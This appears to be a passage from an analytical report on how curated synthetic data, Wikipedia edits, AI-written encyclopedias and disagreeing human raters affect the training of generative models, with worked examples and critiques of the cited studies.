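Real data also keeps B from disappearing. Half of the real data shows B, so if real data makes up half of the training data, B's share can never fall below 25%, however strongly people prefer A.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results about such mixtures. One is that the average of exp(r) always exceeds its level in the real data by at least a certain amount. In the example, this guarantees an average of about 1.52, compared with 1.5 in the real data, but the actual average settles higher, at 1.64.

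The other result limits how far the model can move from the real data, but it applies only if picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. Midjourney shows four candidates, so picks would have to make up less than 25%. If they make up 10%, no output can become more than 1.5 times as common as it is in the real data. The half-real example doesn't meet this condition, so only the floor applies to B in that case.

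### The CIFAR-10 experiments

To test the theory on images, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. They trained a generator on the 50,000 training photographs. In each round, it produced 50,000 new images, and a simulated user picked 2,500 of them for retraining. The simulated user's rewards came from a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that an image belongs to each class.

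In the first experiment, the reward was the probability that an image showed an airplane. By the tenth round, the generator produced almost only airplanes, as the theory predicts.

The second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its top-ranked class. This reward was designed to favour no class, but the class shares still became more and more unequal. The classifier tends to give higher confidence scores to some classes than others, so images from those classes were selected more often, and each round of retraining increased their advantage. Three repeats gave similar results. A developer who asks people to pick the clearest picture could cause the same problem if some subjects are easier to depict clearly.

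The researchers then repeated the confidence experiment with two real images for every picked one. The average reward still rose before levelling off, and the classes remained roughly equal.

The Fréchet Inception Distance got much worse in the two experiments without real data. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal classes, because precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, went up. Such a loop can therefore improve the typical image while making the collection less varied, and someone who looks at only a few images might not notice.

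### When people want different things

The theory so far assumes that everyone has the same rewards. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a mixed taste that everyone shares from a population split into two camps, but the difference matters in a retraining loop with very large K. Suppose people pick B over A 30% of the time. B disappears if they all share the same mixed taste, but it keeps 30% of the output if 30% of them always want B and the rest always want A.

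*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its model, each pick follows one of two reward functions, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. If K is very large and the outputs that score best on one function score badly on the other, each type's final share of the outputs is close to the probability that its reward function is used. The paper describes this as a fair bargain between the two groups because it maximises a weighted product of their gains.

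Real users choose from only a few candidates, which can hurt the minority. Suppose again that 30% of people always pick B if they can. If B is rare and users see K = 2 candidates, B's share of its supporters' picks is at most double its share of the candidates, and the others almost never pick it. Its overall share is therefore multiplied by about 0.6 every round, and it vanishes. With K = 4 it settles at about 12%, and with K = 10 at about 29%. In general, a minority type like B survives only if its supporters make more than 1/K of the picks.

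Falahati and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, again with a classifier in place of users. They measured diversity by entropy, which the table shows as the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance is better.

| Preferences behind the picks | Equivalent number of classes | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
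| Two, split 30% to 70% | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 40% to 60% | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split evenly | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Five, split evenly | 5.4 | 35.9 |

More preferences led to more variety only when the split was fairly even. The 30% minority had practically no effect on the final mix, although it should have kept about 30% under the theory for large K. A small number of candidates would explain this, and imperfect training may have contributed. This result is a reason not to rely on varied users to keep a generator varied, since even a large group can lose nearly all its influence.

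Groups also need to want clearly different things for the model's outputs to stay varied. In a simulation with simple numerical data, the model kept both types of output when the two groups' favourites were far apart, but moved to a compromise when they were close. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, two simulated groups wanted texts of different lengths, and the lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart.

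*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) also extends the theory to users with different preferences, and analyses when the retraining loop is stable with and without real data. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), honest picks may have the opposite of the effect users intended if several models train on one another's outputs. A later section on manipulation covers *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), which studies deliberately bad picks.

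### Tastes that drift

People's tastes may also change in response to what models show them. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed users' opinions on a subject (*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, October 2026). These experiments make such changes plausible, but they don't show how quickly people's taste in generated outputs changes.

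In their model, a list of numbers describes each output's features, such as its style or subject, and another list describes how much users currently like each feature. An output's reward is higher the better the two lists match. After each round of retraining, users' tastes move a fraction d of the way towards the model's average output:

new taste = (1 − d) × old taste + d × (average features of the new outputs).

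Retraining on users' picks can have the opposite outcome if their tastes move towards what the model produces. Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs are A, but users slightly prefer B and pick it from 55% of pairs that contain one of each. If their tastes never change and they pick from a very large set of outputs each time, the share of A falls to about 50% after seven rounds and eventually to zero. If their tastes instead move halfway towards the model's output in each round, A still drops to 77% in the first round, but by then users have seen so much of it that they have begun to prefer it. After seven rounds, A makes up 99% of outputs and users strongly prefer it. Someone who looked only at the final picks would not see that users originally preferred B, and would conclude that the model had learned what people wanted.

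Wei and colleagues call this kind of outcome winner lock-in. They prove that without real data, any output can become the winner, meaning that the model produces only that output and users like its features best. Which output wins depends on the starting point. But their proof that an early lead causes lock-in covers only very large leads. If the types of output share no features, the proof requires that the future winner already make up more than 87.5% of the output and that users' tastes already be close to it.

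In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who liked airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds of retraining. When the users liked cats instead, cats came to dominate. GPT-2 behaved similarly with news articles, with sports stories passing 90% within ten rounds. An older type of image generator changed more slowly, reaching about 59% airplanes after ten rounds, and its pictures became blurry.

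We can learn little about drift from these experiments, because tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Over 20 rounds that adds up to at most 18%, so a fixed taste for airplanes would have produced nearly the same result. When the researchers raised the rate to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly, because tastes first moved towards the varied pictures the model was still producing.

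Real data prevented lock-in. With 90% real data in every round, the ten classes stayed close to equal whether users had started out liking airplanes or cats. With 50% real data, airplanes settled at about half of the output. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to the same final state from any starting point, but for users who choose as decisively as the simulated ones did, the proof applies only if picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiment is better explained by the minimum share that real data guarantees each class. If 90% of the training data is real and split equally among ten classes, every class keeps at least 9% of the total, and none can exceed 19%.

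A developer can use the same floor to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that real pictures of these cost 25 to 30 times as much as real pictures of airplanes or cars. When half the data was real and the real pictures were spread evenly over the ten classes, the four protected classes ended at between 5.9% and 7.7%. The researchers then cut the real data to a third but took nearly all of it from the protected classes, and all four met the target at about 7% higher cost. This mixture contained no real pictures of birds, cats, deer or dogs, so it did not protect those classes.

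### How close are these loops to real training?

Developers rarely throw away all their old data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Meta's training collections for its Llama language models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three generations. They conclude that the most dramatic predictions of collapse assume unrealistic conditions, though they take the loss of rare kinds of data seriously. Their argument relies partly on the results for accumulated data, which come from work Schaeffer also co-wrote. It also concerns pretraining on web text, and a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best outputs may be closer to the conditions those predictions assume.

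When users write prompts, retraining on their picks seems more likely to narrow the style of pictures made from the same prompt than to remove whole subjects. The CIFAR-10 generators received no prompts, so a preference for airplanes could push frogs out of the data. A Midjourney user who asks for a frog gets four frogs and has to pick one. Frogs will therefore stay in the data as long as people ask for them, but they may all come to look alike.

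The parts of such a loop exist outside the laboratory. Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B, a collection of web images, already contains generated pictures. JourneyDB consists entirely of pictures that users picked. This shows that picks can reach a later model, but not how much they change it. The experiments by the Ferbach, Falahati and Wei teams used classifiers or simple formulas in place of users, so they don't measure the effect on the web or in a deployed product either.

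Meta's chat characters are closer to a deployed loop, since the team repeatedly fine-tuned them on selected replies that the characters had generated. Their tone became increasingly positive, as repeated selection would make it if the reward models favoured cheerful replies. But Meta also changed the training data and methods between versions, and new conversations with users entered the data throughout. To isolate the effect of the loop, the team would have needed a second series of models trained on randomly chosen replies.

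## How much does an encyclopedia influence what a model says?

Real data limits how far a retraining loop can drift, so it matters who writes and checks that data. Wikipedia is probably the curated source that language model developers have used most widely. Its articles can reach a model in three ways. Developers include them in the pretraining text, sometimes several times. Some have also used them as examples of good writing for filters that select other web pages for training. And a chatbot with web access can look up an article while answering a question, which is called retrieval.

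### Wikipedia's share of the training text

Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training data for BERT, a 2018 Google model for analysing text, according to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022). Later models needed far more text than Wikipedia contains, so its share of the data fell, and developers partly offset this by repeating it during training. English Wikipedia was about 0.6% of the text OpenAI collected for GPT-3 but 3% of the text used in training, because OpenAI went through it 3.4 times. Meta also repeated Wikipedia, in 20 languages, when training its first LLaMA model.

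The best documented recent corpus looks very different. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open models, lists every source in the pretraining mixture:

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Share from Wikipedia | Passes through Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 3% | 3.4 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.4 trillion | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.9 trillion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

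The Olmo 3 figure covers the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia, plus Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks. The share is about a hundred times smaller than LLaMA's. Olmo 3's whole corpus is only about four times larger than LLaMA's, so the difference is mainly due to Olmo 3 using less Wikipedia text. It uses 2.5 billion tokens, compared with about 63 billion for LLaMA, which included more languages and repeated the articles. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a research mixture with 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, slightly more than Olmo 3 uses, but this makes up 6% of the mixture because the total is only 60 billion tokens.

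The 0.04% understates Wikipedia's presence somewhat, because web crawls also pick up Wikipedia pages and sites that copy them. The Olmo team prefers to save small, valuable sources for midtraining, a later stage with 100 billion tokens of selected text, so Wikipedia may have more weight there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the training mixtures for their current models, so we don't know whether they still repeat Wikipedia in training.

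### Training with more or less Wikipedia

The Olmo team could have repeated Wikipedia in its training data, since it repeated its collection of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times and its code three times. To choose the proportions, the team trained many very small models (30 million parameters) on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicted test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best prediction. The team says it applied this method across all its pretraining sources, and Wikipedia ended up with almost exactly the share it had in the collected text. This suggests that extra copies would not have helped much on the team's tests, but the evidence is weak because models this small can't store many of the facts we would expect an encyclopedia to supply.

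*It's All Training* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a model with 600 million parameters pretrained only on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times. After further training on conversations and exam questions, it scored 24.0% on the MMLU test, where guessing gets 25%. A matching model trained on educational PDFs also scored near chance (25.6%), so the failure isn't specific to encyclopedias. A third model of the same size, trained on machine-written text, beat both by 16 to 17 points on a set of multiple-choice tests. Wikipedia alone therefore seems to be poor pretraining data for a small model. Neither experiment shows how much a large model would lose if its developer left Wikipedia out.

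### Filters that learned from Wikipedia

Wikipedia can also affect which other pages a model learns from. It was part of the reference text that defined good writing for GPT-3's quality filter. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using equal parts Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as the reference text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Students from very different places write about similar things in these newspapers.

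The filter's scores depended strongly on subject. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9.

Schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas also got higher scores, even when the researchers held the other factors constant. Each effect was modest, but they add up. The researchers' formula predicts that schools in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than schools in a fully rural area where 20% do, if homes in the urban area cost four times as much. Location accounts for 6.9 of those points, education for 2.4 and home values for 2.0. These are averages, and the formula explains only 14% of the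 variation between schools.

The filter did not identify accurate writing, so accuracy cannot excuse its preference for certain backgrounds. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores. On essays from an English language exam, the score correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. The filter therefore seems to give high scores to formal writing on subjects common in the reference text, whether or not it is true.

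Gururangan and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from Wikipedia, because books and popular web pages made up the other two thirds of the reference text. They didn't train a model on the filtered pages, but they cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which aggressive filtering of this kind made models worse at later tasks.

Newer filters may have different biases. The good examples for Olmo 3's classifier come from instruction data, chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and none come from Wikipedia. So Wikipedia has lost influence in this corpus, both as training text and as a standard for judging other text.

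### An experiment with 125 edits

Even if Wikipedia as a whole has little weight, a few articles could still affect what a model learns about a narrow subject. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) claim to have shown this in *Small edits, large models*, a study of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. These volunteers add sourced passages on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and other subjects, and had made 125 edits to 115 articles.

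The researchers used data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much a given training document affected a model's predictions. Their first method, TrackStar, compares gradients. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on that document. The loss is lower the more probable the model finds the text. If the model takes one simple training step on a document, then

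change in loss on a question ≈ −(step size) × (document gradient · question gradient).

When the gradients for a document and a question point in similar directions, training on the document should also lower the loss on the question. TrackStar ranks documents by an adjusted version of the dot product of these gradients.

For this test, Brazilek and colleagues took 36 pairs of passages from 31 of the articles. One passage in each pair was about animal welfare and the other about something else, such as the company's history. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 about the same organisations and people on other matters, such as how many stores a supermarket has. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, supplied the gradients. If the topic made no difference, half of the highest-ranked passages would be about animal welfare:

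| Passages counted | Animal welfare passages among them, welfare questions | Animal welfare passages among them, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

Their second method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to estimate how the loss on a question would change if one document had been missing from training. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 236 documents, half of them passages from the edits and half random Wikipedia passages. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, all ten of the most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were edits, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other questions. The edits that most consistently ranked highest contained concrete, dated details, such as a restaurant group's commitment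 to stop using eggs from caged hens.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 1B model on the edits alone and another on the random passages alone. They measured perplexity, which is exp(average loss per token). A perplexity of 8.4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8.4 equally likely tokens.

| Version of the model | Perplexity on animal welfare passages | Perplexity on random Wikipedia passages |
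|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

On animal welfare passages, the model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity than the model trained on random passages, and 29% lower perplexity than it had before fine-tuning.

### Does the experiment support the claim?

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits have already shaped how the leading chatbots handle animal welfare. Their results don't establish this, because almost any text on animal welfare might have produced them. A passage about cage-free eggs resembles a question about cage-free eggs more than a random passage about a battleship or a pop song does. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these particular edits from that of animal welfare text in general. Comparing each article before and after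 its edit would have come closer to separating the two, but they decided against it because the versions would share too much content.

The TrackStar test has better controls, because both passages in a pair come from the same article. But TrackStar can score a document whether or not the model was trained on it, and the study gives no dates for the edits and doesn't check whether Llama was trained on them. In the other two tests, the researchers put the edits into the training data themselves.

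The perplexity result is also less impressive than it sounds. The abstract calls the test passages "held-out", but the methods section describes no separate test set, so the models were apparently tested on the same passages they were trained on. We would expect almost any model to improve on its own training passages, and the copy trained on random passages improved on those passages by 26%.

None of the tests measured a chatbot's answers. The published example questions contain no answers, and some are only search phrases such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs", so MAGIC seems to have measured how well the model predicts the wording of a question rather than what it would reply. The effects were also small. Removing an average edit would raise the loss on animal welfare questions by about 0.003 more than removing an average random passage. If that is the usual loss per token, each token's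 probability would change by about 0.3%.

To extend the result to large models, Brazilek and colleagues estimate how far a bigger training corpus would dilute the edits. They assume that Llama 3.2 1B trained on about 1 trillion tokens, and that a leading model trains on 15 trillion but gives Wikipedia three times the normal weight and passes through it three times:

dilution = 15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7.

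They estimate that dilution would weaken the effect by a factor of 2 to 5, and argue that it would survive. Both assumptions behind this estimate are doubtful. Olmo 3 gives Wikipedia no extra weight, which contradicts the study's statement that every known mixture does. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) puts the training of Llama 3.2 1B at 9 trillion tokens, which on its own would make the dilution smaller. But the calculation uses the wrong baseline, because the experiment measured fine-tuning, in which the edits made up half of the documents. In Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, 115 articles would be about one document in 34 million. Influence needn't shrink in exact proportion, but a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 5 is hard to believe.

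The researchers also point out that news sites and campaign groups publish the same facts, so these will appear many times in a large model's training data. This repetition makes models more likely to learn about a supermarket's broken promise on eggs, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they learned it from the Wikipedia edits, since the other sources might have been enough.

A related experiment, *Assert, don't describe*, comes closer to measuring opinions. It trained models on text with and without particular stylistic features, then tested their stance on animal welfare. Seven of the ten features shifted the models towards concern for animals, but concrete wording shifted them away from it. If this is also true of Wikipedia, the detailed edits that ranked highest in the MAGIC test may not be the best at changing a model's attitude. The larger of the two models was also harder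 to shift, but Brazilek and colleagues expect the effect to persist and probably strengthen in larger models.

Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the study discloses that all three authors have ties to animal welfare research organisations. This doesn't invalidate their measurements, but other researchers should repeat them, preferably by training models on the articles with and without the edits and comparing their answers.

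An edit probably has a faster and more direct effect through retrieval than through training. The marketing firm Beutler Ink reports that a photograph of the reporter Maxwell Zeff replaced one of Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, in Spiegel's Wikipedia article. Within 48 hours, AI platforms were showing Zeff's picture when the reporter searched for Spiegel. This is only an anecdote, but training a new model takes much longer than two days, so the platforms must have looked up the picture.

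### How reliable is Wikipedia?

In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to review 42 science entries and reported about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopaedia Britannica. Britannica disputed the method. Wikipedia has changed a lot since then, and a comparison of English science articles is weak evidence of how accurate it is on politics or companies, or in other languages.

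Johnson and Lescak, of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, explain why its more than 300 language editions differ. Each edition has its own editors and many of its own rules, including rules on which sources count as reliable. Editors can only summarise what somebody has published, so subjects with few accessible sources in a language get thinner coverage or an outsider's view. On English Wikipedia, filters and bots catch much vandalism before publication or within moments of it, but smaller editions often lack such tools. Some editions also contain many articles that bots generated from databases, repeating the same sentences for town after town. A model that learns a language from such an edition may learn these stock sentences better than the language in general.

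A small edition is also easier to take over. Brazilek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kharazian, Starbird and Hill of the Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which showed how a small group can capture an edition's governance. Johnson and Lescak warn that editions without a diverse community can fail to stay neutral, especially on history and politics. For a model developer, this is a systematic bias. The articles look well edited and agree with one another, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

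Organised editing can also shift an article's emphasis without breaking any rule. When Brazilek and her co-authors summarised their study in a forum post, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, one reader objected that Wikipedia is supposed to be neutral and not a propaganda tool. Another pointed to its ban on recruiting people off-site to influence its decisions. Defenders replied that the edits cite reliable sources, and that the ban concerns disputes between editors, not invitations to improve articles. Both sides have a point, because every added sentence can be accurate while the article as a whole gives more space to one concern than it would have without the campaign. A company's public relations staff could use the same method to shift the emphasis the other way.

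### Machine-written text in Wikipedia

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated how much language models have influenced Wikipedia's wording. They asked GPT-4o-mini to revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and recorded which words it used more or less often than the editors had. They then looked for the same changes in real articles. For a single word, the estimate works out as

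influence = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (expected frequency × relative change when a model revises the text).

Suppose editors normally use "additionally" 100 times per million words and a model's revision doubles this to 200. If the articles now contain it 101 times per million words, the estimated influence is 1%. The researchers combined many words in this way, subtracted the trend from before ChatGPT, and found an influence of about 1% in some subject categories by 2025. The result varied with the words they chose, and it doesn't show whether models rewrote a few articles completely or many articles lightly. Editors who have read a lot of chatbot prose may also start to write like a chatbot.

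At 1%, Wikipedia is still overwhelmingly human text, and the loss of real data that drives a retraining loop is a distant risk. Huang and colleagues also simulated how heavier use could affect the tests developers use to compare models. Some translation tests take sentences from Wikipedia and score models against human translations. When the researchers replaced all the French translations with ones by GPT-4o-mini, a Facebook model's score rose from 87.0 to 96.8, overtaking a Helsinki model that rose from 88.4 to 89.4. Replacing every translation goes far beyond anything they observed on Wikipedia.

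### Citations and AI-written encyclopedias

Chatbots with web access often cite Wikipedia. The marketing company Ahrefs gave ChatGPT 13.6 million prompts, and nearly 2.9 million of the responses (21%) cited English Wikipedia, according to The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. A citation shows that the chatbot found the page, but the page may not have changed the answer, which the model might already have known from training. Text from training can also influence an answer without being cited.

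In the same test, 263,000 responses (1.9%) cited Grokipedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this encyclopedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. The chatbot Grok writes and revises Grokipedia's articles and chooses their sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles.

Estimates of Grokipedia's reach differ widely. Another marketing company, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. The estimates differ partly because a response can contain several citations, and probably also because the companies used different questions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* adds Ahrefs' counts for other services, which include about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini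 and two from Perplexity. By October 2026 Ahrefs had counted 24.9 million AI citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia, a ratio of 70 to 1, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). The earlier ratio was 11 to 1, but it covered only ChatGPT, so the change may not mean that Grokipedia is being cited less relative to Wikipedia.

Much of Grokipedia is copied or adapted from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles within days of the launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia. The articles with the notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, and the rest averaged 0.77, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Some articles without the notice were still word-for-word copies, including one about a power station that reproduced a typing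 error.

The citations differed more. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked them against a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate sources they often discuss:

| Citations and articles | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

This comparison favours Wikipedia because its own editors wrote the list. Triedman also does contract work for a Wikimedia company. However, independent ratings of websites gave a similar result. Grokipedia's articles are also much longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each article has more chances to include a bad source.

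Claims from one company's encyclopedia can reach users through another company's chatbot. The Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions and got nine citations of Grokipedia, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*. In one answer, the chatbot repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness. It didn't cite Grokipedia when the newspaper prompted it to repeat well-known falsehoods, such as those about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and shows which ones it used. The Guardian hand-picked its questions and asked too few to measure how often this happens, but the results suggest that the risk is greatest for obscure subjects, where a chatbot has few other pages to choose from.

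Mistakes may also last longer in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. In August 2026 Techdirt reported on an investigation by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, which found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April. Several users had suggested adding SpaceX's 12 June stock market launch to the company's article, and their edits were still waiting for review.

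## How far do people agree, and what does a majority of votes mean?

People who compare a model's answers often disagree, and they usually judge alone, whereas Wikipedia's editors can argue about a sentence until they settle on a version. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of models tuned to summarise Reddit posts, found that two paid labelers preferred the same summary 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, with a range from 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

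*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labelers who had not taken the project's screening test agreed slightly more often (77%), so screening did not obviously help. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had judged its crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated their conversations with the model were.

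Agreement varies just as much in newer collections. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 comparisons. For *SocialArena* (2026), three raters each chose one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items and two of the three on another 53%, so two raters picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

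These percentages are hard to compare because guessing also produces some agreement. Two people guessing between two answers agree half the time, but with four labels they agree only a quarter of the time. InstructGPT's 73% is therefore about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and SocialArena's 57% is about 42% of the way. Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance, using how often each rater chose each label. It can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, yet kappa was zero, because two raters who accept items at those rates would agree just as often by chance.

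For images, the outside raters who tried to predict Pick-a-Pic users' choices got only 26% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Kirstain and colleagues note that prompts may leave out details the user cares about.

### Mistakes or differences of taste?

Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, but people choose B by mistake 20% of the time. Two people agree if both choose A (64%) or both choose B (4%), so they agree 68% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B. Two people picked at random also agree 68% of the time.

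Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because the careless voters would repeat their earlier choices 68% of the time and the careful ones always would. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated the task three days later. These ten preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

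With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. People may also have good reasons to change their minds in three days. But if people agree with their own earlier choices about as often as they agree with other people's, stable differences in taste can't explain most of the disagreement.

The researchers' 95% agreement after discussion also suggests that some disagreement comes from error, since people who talk can notice mistakes they had missed, though some may have given in to a colleague. Other evidence suggests that raters' preferences really differ. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. Two careful raters may weigh these qualities differently, so that one prefers a thorough answer about medicines and the other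 a cautious one. For images, reward models with personal weights predicted users' picks better than one with shared weights, which also suggests that users have stable tastes of their own.

Taking a majority vote doesn't reveal whether labelers disagree because of mistakes or sincere differences of opinion. In the summarisation study, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. We would expect an increase to about 78% if every labeler and researcher had the same 83% chance of giving the more common verdict. The calculation is the same whether the other 17% are mistakes or sincere opinions.

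The same caution applies to comparisons between groups of raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, used data in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Two groups with identical preferences could produce that rate, so it doesn't by itself show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. If all four people came from one population in which 80% prefer A, and ties weren't allowed, the groups would pick opposite winners in 11% of the cases where each group agreed internally.

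The disagreements mostly cancelled out in the overall results, and both groups ranked six models in the same order. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. To investigate the causes of disagreement, a developer needs to know who made each judgement, and two of the four datasets Jha considered either lacked this information or had only one rater per item.

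### How random errors shrink a lead

Suppose again that 80% of people prefer A, and that random errors reverse 20% of votes. Of every 100 votes, 80 are meant for A and 20 for B. Errors move 16 of A's votes to B and 4 of B's votes to A, so A's recorded share is 80 − 16 + 4 = 68%. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's true lead is ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, but the fitted lead is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75.

More votes make the estimate more precise without correcting it. With 100 votes, the recorded share will usually be within nine points of 68%, and with 10,000 it will usually be within one point. The errors strike at random, but they cost the leading answer more votes because it has more to lose, so they create a bias towards a tie. A developer who knows the flip rate f, the share of votes that errors reverse, can undo it:

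true share = (recorded share − f) / (1 − 2f).

Without knowing f, the developer can't choose between these explanations of a recorded 68%:

| Flip rate | True share preferring A | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 95% | 2.94 |

Voting errors shrink large leads the most. If 20% of votes are reversed, even a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so no fitted lead can exceed 1.39. The two answers still keep their order as long as errors affect both equally and reverse fewer than half of the votes.

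Experimental results match this arithmetic. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models kept most of their accuracy when researchers reversed 30% of the training labels, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the labels with random ones, accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong preference labels affect tuned models. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, reversed some of its preferences, and used the resulting labels to tune a 770-million-parameter model by DPO. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the tuned model's win rate against its starting version by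 less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

A stronger KL penalty did not help. When errors were concentrated in pairs whose answers had similar scores, discarding those pairs helped, even though the best cut-off removed more than half of the data. But Gao and colleagues chose these pairs with the same reward model that defined which answer was better, and a real developer wouldn't have that model.

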